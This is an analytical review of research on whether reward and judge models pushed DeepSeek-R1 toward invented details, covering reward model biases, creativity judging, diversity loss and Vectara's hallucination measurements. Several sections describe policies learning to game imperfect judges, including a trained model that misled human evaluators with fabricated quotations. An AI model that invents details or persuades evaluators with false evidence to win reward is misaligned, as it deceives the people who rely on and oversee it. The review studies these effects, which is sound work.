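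But instead of average scores, GRPO uses each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take a group with three plain answers that score 7.0 and one answer with an invented detail. If the judge misses the invention, that answer scores 7.6 and its advantage is +1.73. If the judge catches it, the answer scores 3.0 and its advantage is −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 4.0 count equally, so training favors invention on average until the judge catches half of it. This is an extreme case because the three plain answers tie exactly. Any spread among their scores makes the penalty larger than the reward, so the break-even catch rate in a real group is probably between 13% and 50%.

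Preference pairs raise a similar problem, since the usual loss function for a reward model uses only which answer won, not by how much. An answer with an invented detail wins narrowly if the judge misses the invention and loses badly if the judge catches it. DeepSeek's filter, which drops close pairs, would have helped by removing many of the pairs where such answers won and keeping those where they lost.

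The average catch rate can also mislead, because a good judge can still encourage invention in areas it cannot check. If a judge catches 60% of false dates but only 5% of invented private remarks, and the policy produces equal numbers of each, the judge catches almost a third of all inventions. An answer with a false date then averages about 4.8, but one with an invented remark averages about 7.4, above the 7.0 for an honest answer. Training would teach the policy to get its dates right and make up more remarks.

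One such area is whatever neither the judge nor the policy knows. V3 and R1 share a base model, so they probably had many of the same gaps. A policy tends to make things up where its knowledge runs out, and a judge from the same family would be weakest in those same places.

### A reward model that favours made-up facts

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) provides the most direct test of this mechanism. It studies Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open-weight reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. To measure the model's bias towards a feature, such as bold text, Wang and colleagues had three language models from different companies make minimal edits to sampled answers, producing pairs that differed in little besides that feature. The bias is the average difference in reward between the two versions.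 They also showed the pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, as a cheap substitute for human judgement.

One of the 20 topics Wang and colleagues used consisted of questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened. On this topic, an automated search found that the reward model favoured answers that used a short, uncited quotation from a named official as evidence. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they wrote a test by hand to check whether the reward model favoured answers with specific, invented details about the event that were not glaringly false.

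The judge model did prefer the invented details. They raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning the comparison under the Bradley–Terry model. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, chose the version with the invented details only 15.6% of the time.

A small reward model strongly favoured invention, while a capable judge, Sonnet 4.5, rejected it in more than four out of five cases. If rejection means that the judge detected the invention, its detection rate was far above both break-even points, and training on its verdicts would have discouraged this kind of invention. V3 is older and would probably have detected less, but nobody seems to have run the same test on it.

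The questions may also have made the judge's task easier than usual. If an event never took place, a judge can reject any detailed description of it on that fact alone. An invented remark by Marie Curie is much harder to detect, because she was a real person and could have said it.

The search is also limited because it looked for features that the reward model rated favorably and Sonnet 4.5 rated unfavorably, so it can show that such biases exist but not how common they are. It found 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. Some have nothing to do with imagination, such as the reward model's preference for triple spaces between words.

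### Accuracy on factual answers

The same Skywork model does well on a standard test of factual judgement. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and judge models on 475 factual prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers contained natural mistakes, and others came from models told to make subtle errors. Random choice would be 25% accurate.

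| Model | Type | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | Judge model | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge model | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge model | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge model | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge model | 67.4% |

Skywork's 84.6% means that in 15.4% of the groups, at least one inaccurate answer scored as high as the accurate one or higher. Each group had three inaccurate answers, so a typical one did this between 5% and 15% of the time. On average, Skywork ranks errors correctly far more often than either break-even point requires. But it still gave 2.52 extra points for details about fictitious events, which shows that a judge can catch most errors overall and still reward one kind of invention heavily.

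The benchmark probably makes the models look somewhat better at spotting errors than they are. Malik and colleagues had two language models independently label each answer accurate or inaccurate, and kept the answer only if the labels agreed. This excluded any error that only one of the two caught, and an error that both missed would have been labeled accurate. The researchers only spot-checked the labels. They also didn't design the wrong answers to be more attractive than the right one, so the test measures whether a model can spot errors when nothing in particular would lead it to overlook them.

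A judge model may also overlook factual errors when it favours the style of the answer that contains them. For its chat questions, *RM-Bench* (2024) took accurate answers by GPT-4o and produced versions with planted factual errors. After human annotators checked that the originals were correct and the altered versions contained the errors, 183 pairs remained. The full benchmark, which also covers other subjects, varies the answers' style (length and formatting). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked reward model chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer also had the favoured style, and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the favoured style, accuracy fell to 46.6%, which is below chance.

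As in the Lisbon example, one answer was more appealing but contained an error, and the judge preferred it slightly more often than not. Its appeal came from length and formatting, though, so it would take a further experiment to show that a striking image or an invented witness has the same effect.

### The cost of admitting doubt

The plain answer in the Lisbon example is not penalized for its honesty. But an honest writer often has to admit ignorance, and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some of the answers. A sensible scorer would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one last. All five models preferred confident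 wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Suppose the honest answer loses half a point for stating that no reliable eyewitness quotation is available, which lowers its score to 6.5. Compared with that answer, an invented quotation gains 1.1 points if the judge misses it and loses 3.5 if the judge catches it. Inventing a quotation therefore raises the expected score until the judge catches 24% of cases, up from 13% without the half-point deduction.

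A confident tone may also make a judge less likely to catch an invented detail. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues in which human raters were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive text, both when the researchers manipulated the assertiveness and when they only measured it. If judge models share this weakness, they will miss confident inventions more often, as well as score them higher when they miss them.

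Reward models seem to have some information about which answers are right, even when their scores reflect it badly. Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct answers. Afterwards, the models favoured hedging on questions they had got wrong and directness on questions they had got right.

### Lists, jargon and fog

Much of the evidence on biased judges concerns features that are easier to isolate than imagination. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, any traces it left should appear in both. Four reward models and three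 judge models chose between the versions. Three people also voted on each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice.

The models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on list formatting in only about 15% of pairs, so a strong preference is not necessarily a mistake. Across all five features, disagreement averaged 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, it exceeded 50% among the reward models, which is worse than chance. The judge models stood out on flattery, which they preferred in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

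None of these features is imagination, and the result for vagueness suggests that judges don't reward vivid detail as such. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer lists several benefits for weight, body composition, health and well-being, each too general to be wrong. If judges rewarded vivid detail, the specific answer should win easily, but the vague one makes more claims. Apparent completeness may therefore matter more than vividness, in which case a policy could raise its score by becoming blander. Still, inventing details and being vague both let an answer address more points than its author's knowledge would support.

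Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined the human preference data used to train the four reward models. When only one of two answers used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, a weak preference. For lists the figure was 65.5%. The reward models amplified such preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

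V3 could likewise have rejected every invention it detected and still passed on a bias towards detail to R1's reward model. Well-informed answers tend to contain names, dates and quotations, and they tend to win comparisons on merit. A reward model trained on those results could learn to give high scores to such details, including false ones. That would also explain Skywork's preference for invented details, even if nobody had labelled them as good.

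Reward models may also favor polished writing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used an automated method to explain the scores that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave to 50 pairs of answers. Its six candidate explanations included redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Both are close to embellishment as defined here, but the evidence is preliminary because it comes from only one model and 50 pairs.

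Elaboration does not always raise a score. When Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems, an older reward model scored the long ones higher, as expected. Several newer models scored the short ones higher, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

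### When people were the judges

Human judges can also miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained one version with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, and another with a reward model that imitated human evaluations of this kind of argument. They then asked 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide within three minutes whether the model's answers were right.

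With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers after training, up from 46.7% before. With the more specialised reward, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and in a parallel programming experiment it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The trained model persuaded people partly with invented evidence. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also fabricated evidence, but its fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Wen and colleagues use examples to show that training made fabrications more convincing, but they don't count them, so their study doesn't show whether training made them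 more frequent.

They also trained a version with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and it misled people far less when it was wrong. The problem was evidently a reward that could not reliably distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) goes further, arguing on philosophical grounds that training on human preferences makes models indifferent to truth. That seems too strong, since the people in this experiment still rejected about a third of the wrong answers, and reward models do far better than chance on factual tests. The reward does depend on whether an answer is true, but unevenly, and a policy can learn when it doesn't.

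### What happens after removing one bias

If the only problem were that judges prefer long or elaborate answers, a developer could subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with GRPO, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against the same Skywork reward model. They used no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each run four times.

The strong penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's stated confidence in its answers from 0.80 to 0.84, and that confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Scores on a multiple-choice exam did not change, so the model had not lost ability in general. The researchers suggest that the penalty removed hedging, among other things, and left the more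 confident phrasing that reward models score highly. They call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that training shifts from the bias the developer has penalised to one the developer has not.

DeepSeek's gentler control, which balanced length across the preference pairs, carries a similar risk in principle, because a reward model that cannot use length may rely more on confidence or the appearance of detail. Developers might not notice this change. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found none that reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

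The runs without a length penalty are perhaps more informative for R1. Skywork is the reward model that gave 2.52 extra points for invented details, yet after 600 steps of training against it, the policy's quiz accuracy and stated confidence were the same as at the start. A policy does not necessarily learn its reward model's bias. The training prompts may have offered few chances to invent details, or larger differences in quality may have outweighed the bias. Quiz questions with short answers are also unlikely to reveal embellishment, so the policy might have begun to embellish longer answers without any effect on its TriviaQA score.

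### Judges and their own relatives

A judge from the policy's own family might share the policy's taste as well as its gaps in knowledge. Direct evidence for this is modest. Fein and colleagues cite a finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Their own experiments found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, which is a slightly different effect.

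A judge's general preference for a model family's writing would do little harm within GRPO, because all the outputs in a group come from the same policy and would receive much the same bonus. It matters more when a judge compares answers by different models to build preference pairs. The judge could then reward familiar phrasing, along with any tendency the family has to invent details.

Developers also have a good reason to use a judge from the same lineage as the policy. In training experiments, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model from a different lineage could make the results significantly worse, even if it scored well on the benchmark. Building the reward model on its own technology may therefore have been the better choice for DeepSeek, despite the shared blind spots.

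### Judges that check

The strongest argument against the whole mechanism is that developers can make the judge catch more invented details. The simplest way is to ask it only about accuracy instead of overall quality, so that a good sentence can't make up for a false date. Malik and colleagues used two language models this way to label their benchmark, and DeepSeek gave V3 a similar job when V3 had a reference answer to compare against.

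References and searches should help further because the judge no longer depends on its memory. How much they help depends on whether the judge can find the relevant passage and has time to use it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers even with the source text in front of them, but the text was about 5,000 tokens long and they had three minutes. A language model can process a text of that length in seconds.

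A model trained on automated factuality rewards can also improve its score without becoming more accurate. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several training methods that use such rewards. KnowRL looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but ordinary questions don't come with a title, so that part of its reward gave no signal. FactGRPO gave higher rewards to answers with more filler claims, because its factuality score outweighed its relevance score. FAITH rewarded brevity.

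Even with a working search tool, a judge will catch a wrong date more easily than an invented remark, because a search for the remark will find no evidence either way. The judge then has to decide whether to deduct 4 points, half a point or none for that.

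## Does a judge's reward make writing more original or only more ornate?

DeepSeek told V3 to consider "creativity and novelty" when a task needed them, and if the proposed explanation for R1's hallucinations is right, V3 gave them too much weight. But "creativity" can mean several things. A story can be original, so that other models would be unlikely to write it; good in the eyes of experienced readers; or ornate, with a simile in every sentence and a resonant last line. A story can easily have one of these qualities without the others. One about a lighthouse keeper named Elias may be ornate and even moving, but it isn't original. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced this stock pattern of machine-written fiction to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

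### How often judges agree with readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories to a given prompt and vote on them. The winner of each pair had clearly more votes even though it was posted later, and winners were shorter than losers as often as they were longer. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the voters on 70.0% of the pairs, R1 on 71.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained judges, on 73.1%. Guessing would give 50%. Reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%.

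V3's choices therefore matched readers' preferences to some extent. But people wrote these stories, and the benchmark leaves out pairs with close votes, whereas a judge used in training has to compare several attempts by the same model. Fein, Russo and colleagues ran a second test closer to that situation, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 people compared the two. They preferred the story the reward model had ranked best 57% of the time and the one it had ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

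The benchmark in *StoryAlign* is harder. Each of its 1,133 items has four stories, and the judge must pick the one people preferred, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%, and the best existing reward model reached 49.7%. Some reward models scored below 25%, including one at 14.9%. GPT-4o scored 73.3% on items where the preferred story stood out for fluency, but 63.7% where it stood out for creativity. A reward model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75.0%.

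One problem is that existing reward models favour machine-written stories. They did much worse on items where a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the others. The new model's success on these items is a little less impressive than it looks, because a reward model could do well on them just by recognising human prose, and many of its training pairs had a human original as the winner. The labels also call for some caution, because they began as votes by four language models, including R1. People then checked the votes, or ranked the stories themselves where the models strongly disagreed.

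Judge models seem to do worst on answers of nearly equal quality, which is also where GRPO most magnifies the differences between their scores. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. The scores of reward models and judge models correlated less with the human average when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is statistical, since any scorer's correlation with people falls when the answers differ little. It is still a practical problem, because a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally.

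Literary experts have been harsher than Reddit voters. *StoryAlign* cites a 2024 study in which stories by language models were three to ten times less likely than those by professional authors to pass expert evaluation. *Fabula* (2026) reports that writers who worked with such models complained of repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings. More ornate prose would not fix any of these problems. Imitating particular authors may work better, since *Fabula* also describes a later blind experiment in which models fine-tuned on such authors' books wrote short passages that satisfied judges with graduate-level training in writing.

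### What a judge means by "creative"

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people and a judge model to rate 100 human-written stories and 100 machine-written ones on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither was told who wrote each story. On average, people rated the human-written stories 3.16 for creativity and the machine-written ones 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave every machine-written story a 5 for both creativity and originality.

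When people rated a story as creative, they tended to rate it highly for novelty, originality and surprise too. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely tied to elaboration and had no correlation with its surprise ratings. On the human-written stories, the judge also agreed with people most on elaboration, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues also found that the judge tended to give higher originality ratings to stories whose wording was easier for it to predict. That may partly reflect its preference for machine-written prose, which is usually predictable to a language model.

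This is the most direct evidence that a judge asked about creativity may reward embellishment instead. But it comes from a single judge that rated stories one at a time, and its ratings would have been nearly useless for GRPO, because every advantage is zero if every output scores 5. DeepSeek's method of comparing answers in pairs makes a judge draw more distinctions, though they may not be meaningful.

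The word "creative" may be a poor instruction for a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training and used the model from each stage as a judge. As a basic check, they paired stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. Every model passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed but every post-trained model failed, and one chose the shuffled text 87% of the time. V3 is about a hundred times larger and would presumably pass. Its instructions also mentioned creativity only within a broader comparison, so we can probably infer little about R1's reward from this failure.

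### Why preference training narrows what a model writes

If judges rewarded originality, training on their preferences should make a model's outputs more varied. Most of the evidence points the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the narrowing to "typicality bias", the tendency of people who label preference data to favour familiar text. Leaving out a noise term, their reward for an answer $y$ to a given prompt is

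$$R(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is how good the answer really is, and $p(y)$ is the probability that a base model would write it. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets a higher reward.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and checked whether the more probable answer in each pair was rated more helpful. Using two base models to measure probability, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Raters clearly tended to prefer the more probable answer, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, grammatical answer is also more probable than a clumsy one, so some of the measured bias may be good judgement.

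The effect on training follows in two steps. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from that base model, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the reward above turns the typicality term into another factor of $p(y)$, raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, so the new probability of $y$ is proportional to

$$p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

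Suppose a poem has three equally good endings, which the base model would write 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent of $p(y)$ is 3, and the new probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the old ones. The most familiar ending rises to 78%, and the other two fall to 17% and 5%. The bias decides between equally good answers, so it matters most on tasks that have many of them, as most creative writing does. DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001 in R1's first round would make the exponent enormous for almost any $\alpha$. But the formula describes the result of training to completion, and 400 steps probably stop far short of that.

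DeepSeek used V3 instead of human raters to label R1's preference pairs, and there is weaker evidence that judge models share the human bias towards predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a finding that judge models score predictable text higher than people do. But in their own experiment, post-training barely increased the models' preference for predictable stories. They estimate that the increase was probably at most about five percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

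### Imitation narrows writing too

Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss of variety directly, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family with a public checkpoint for each training stage. Each checkpoint wrote many continuations of the same poems. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between two continuations. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

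| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After imitating example answers | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Imitation training removed more than half of the base model's variety, and preference training then halved what remained. Some of the base model's variety may have been rambling of little value. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so it only partly resembles R1's final stage.

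Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which imitation preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that imitation can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the data. In the experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini, imitation reduced surprise per token, as measured by an unrelated model, by 24.9% in Zephyr's stories and 9.2% in OLMo-2's. DPO did not reduce it further for either model. R1 learned much of its writing from examples, so if its stories resemble one another, those examples are at least as likely a cause as V3's judgments.

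Different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both opened a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river.

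Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed this work and found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Two metaphors for time with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, can still score about 0.7 for similarity because they share a subject, length and tone. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. There was also no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers given the same prompt might well converge on it too.

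Neither paper shows that preference training caused the convergence, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from shared pretraining data, alignment, or models learning from each other's output. The Tulu result is better evidence about the cause because it uses the same kind of similarity score to compare successive stages of one model on the same prompts. The effect of a shared prompt is present at every stage, so it can't explain the fall.

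Training seems to have made the less typical answers unlikely without erasing them. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tulu models for several continuations at once, each with its probability, diversity stayed at around 30% after preference training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this technique did no better than asking for many answers.

### How each poem gets richer while the collection gets poorer

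A reward can make each text more ornate while making the whole set less varied. Suppose a policy ends 40% of its poems about rain with moonlight on still water, 30% with a neighbour's washing line and 30% with a quarrel over a blocked gutter. The endings are equally good, but the judge adds 0.2 points for moonlight because it looks the most poetic.

1. In a group of four poems, those with moonlight score slightly above the rest. GRPO turns the small lead into a clear advantage, and moonlight becomes more likely.
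2. After many such updates, 90% of the poems end with moonlight and 5% with each of the others. The average score has risen by a tenth of a point, and the average poem has more imagery. Anyone who grades the poems one at a time will see an improvement.
3. The chance that two poems end differently has fallen from 66% to about 19%. This doesn't affect any poem's score, because the judge never checks whether the policy has used an ending before.
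4. About two-thirds of the groups now contain nothing but moonlight. In those groups the bonus cancels out, so training stops pushing towards moonlight, but it doesn't push back towards the washing line either. If a washing line does turn up in another group, it loses.

Rewarding novelty in single texts doesn't prevent this uniformity, so it doesn't produce originality. If a judge gave the 0.2 points to the gutter ending because few poems end that way, the policy would learn to write about gutters. Each poem would score as novel on its own, but the collection would be just as uniform.

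Three stories that Zhang and colleagues print look like the result of such a process, although nobody has traced them to a particular reward. One model wrote all three from the opening "Without a goodbye". In each, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. The first story adds the dent she left in the pillow, the second a lipstick stain on a coffee mug, and the third a bookmark between pages 107 and 108. A judge could reasonably score any one of them highly for its detail.

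### R1's reputation, and a test against V3

Many users, however, thought R1 wrote unusually well. Wei Li, a former head of engineering for language models at the Chinese company Mobvoi, described the excitement in an interview he published as 立委 (2025), *True Story Behind DeepSeek*. He said earlier models wrote fluent prose but fell short at classical Chinese poetry and at imitating the early twentieth-century writer Lu Xun. R1 could do both, he said, and ordinary users who cared little about mathematics suddenly felt they could be poets. He credited the chain of thought, which he believed DeepSeek had extended from science to literature, along with better Chinese data.

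His account is untested opinion, but it is plausible for these two tasks. Classical Chinese verse has strict rules for character count, rhyme and tone pattern, and he said earlier models sometimes missed a rhyme or dropped a character. A model that drafts a line, counts the characters and corrects mistakes before answering should make fewer such errors, and that skill is close to the ones R1 learned from rule-based rewards. Imitating Lu Xun also takes literary skill, but an imitation succeeds by resembling an existing author's work. Praise for either task doesn't show that R1 was original, or that a reward for imagination had improved it.

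*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. R1 and V3 each wrote a short English story for each of 20 premises. Seven students of English or psychology read each pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and had to choose one of the two on each of six questions.

| Question | Votes for R1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
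| Provokes emotion | 61.4% | 51.2–71.6% |
| Narrative complexity | 58.6% | 47.2–71.3% |
| Empathy | 52.9% | 35.2–71.2% |
| Authenticity | 47.9% | 33.5–61.8% |
| Overall preference | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% |
| Engagement | 39.3% | 22.0–54.9% |

Overall, the readers leaned towards V3, though the interval includes an even split. They found R1's stories more emotionally provoking. That is the only clear result in the table, and with six questions, one such result could be luck. If the pattern is real, R1's stories stirred more emotion but readers didn't like them more. The readers also disagreed with each other nearly as often as if they had voted at random, so any difference in quality between the two models must be small.

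A panel of judge models preferred R1's story in 19 of the 20 pairs. The researchers had chosen the panel because its ratings correlated with human ratings (0.644) on an older set of stories, but that agreement evidently did not extend to these pairs. The panel also differed from readers on OpenAI's models. It preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o every time, while readers gave GPT-5 between 60.0% and 62.9% of their votes, depending on how long it reasoned.

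Such results should make us careful with benchmarks that rely on model judges. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that reasoning models, including R1, beat their non-reasoning counterparts on two writing benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin than in mathematics. Both benchmarks are scored by model judges, and in the story test such judges gave R1 a large advantage that readers did not.

The surface style these judges liked was not quite ornate, either. An earlier version of the study found that the panel gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a strong correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score), and that higher scores on most questions went with a slightly less varied vocabulary. The reasoning models' stories had both features. They were also harder for another language model to predict, so the panel was not simply rewarding familiar wording.

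The evidence therefore supports a bias towards creativity only in a narrow sense. Judges tend to reward signs of effort and polish visible in a single text, and the one judge researchers have examined closely on this point mostly treated creativity as elaboration. There is little sign that judges favour originality, and training on preferences usually reduces variety. Judges agree with readers about quality fairly often when stories clearly differ, but much less often when the texts come from the same model. Nobody has run these tests on the reward model DeepSeek used for R1, so the first step of the explanation is still an inference from other judges. The explanation is more plausible, though, if "imaginative" means "elaborated", because a model that has learned to add detail can do so in any answer, whereas a taste for original plots has no obvious use in a question about the boiling point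 of ethanol.

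## Did the reward for open-ended tasks cause DeepSeek-R1's hallucinations?

In the tests that gave R1 its reputation for hallucinating, it added details that weren't in the text it was supposed to stick to. Most of those details seem to have been true, though, and the task was summarizing short passages, which is very different from writing poetry.

### Who proposed the explanation

The hypothesis that R1 hallucinated because a judge rewarded imagination in humanities tasks has no clear author. Wei Li, in an interview published under the name 立委, praised R1's poetry and linked it to the chain of thought, but he did not connect the poetry with hallucination. When the interviewer asked whether a reasoning model might go off track, for instance by writing poetry in the middle of coding, he put the chance at close to zero, because the training had started from a model that already wrote coherently.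 Coherence gives some protection against nonsense but none against hallucination, because an invented remark by Marie Curie can be perfectly coherent.

The closest published claim is in TechNode's March 2025 news article *DeepSeek's popularity fuels concerns over misinformation*. It attributes the difference between R1 and V3 to long chains of reasoning and to a training process that rewards "user-pleasing outputs" and sometimes leads the model to make things up that confirm what users already believe. The article offers no experiment to support the claim about rewards, and that claim is about pleasing users, which is different from being imaginative.

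Ofer Mendelevitch, head of developer relations at Vectara, the company whose tests had started the discussion, offered a third explanation. He told Semafor that reasoning ability alone was not to blame. He thought developers who train a model for reasoning have to take care to maintain its other abilities, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. If so, the model's ability to stick to a source could have declined because nothing in the training maintained it, even if no reward favoured making things up.

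These accounts predict somewhat different errors. A reward for imagination should produce vivid or invented details, and a reward for pleasing users should produce claims they want to hear. Neglect should produce many kinds of errors, including plain misreadings of the source. Examining the details R1 added, as well as counting them, could therefore help distinguish between the accounts.

### Four times the rate, according to one detector

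Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared the two models' summaries of the same articles, testing whether the summaries were faithful to the articles rather than whether they were true. Vectara's own detector, HHEM 2.1, scored each summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent). HHEM is a dedicated classifier, not a general language model with a grading prompt. Vectara sells products that include hallucination detection, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models hallucinate and that its detector catches them.

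The company also scored the summaries with a method from Google's FACTS work that uses general language models as judges, and it reported results for three pairings of judges.

| Scored by | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% |

R1 does worse in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the scorer. It is 10.4 percentage points with Vectara's detector, HHEM, and between 1.1 and 1.4 with the judge models. News reports mostly repeated the HHEM figure. For OpenAI's models, which model did worse also depended on the scorer. The reasoning model o1 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o with HHEM (2.4% against 1.5%) but a lower one with all three pairs of judges.

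The typical R1 summary was about as faithful as the typical V3 summary, with median HHEM scores of 0.91 and 0.93. R1's mean was lower, at 0.82 compared with V3's 0.92, and its scores were much more spread out. The R1 summaries that failed seem to have failed clearly, although Vectara suggests that R1 wrote many borderline summaries. If the 85.7% that passed averaged about 0.91, the rest must have averaged about 0.28 to bring the overall mean down to 0.82. HHEM and the judge models therefore probably disagreed outright about many of R1's summaries.

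### What R1 added

Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, shows what they may have disagreed about. One source text reported only that the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn hosted a programme called *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary called it a South Korean television show. In other examples, R1 described the 2011 film *Rio* as "animated", identified the plants in a police raid on a "grow house" as cannabis, and named COVID-19 as the disease behind case counts dated 14 March. All four additions were correct but absent from the source texts, which makes them benign hallucinations.

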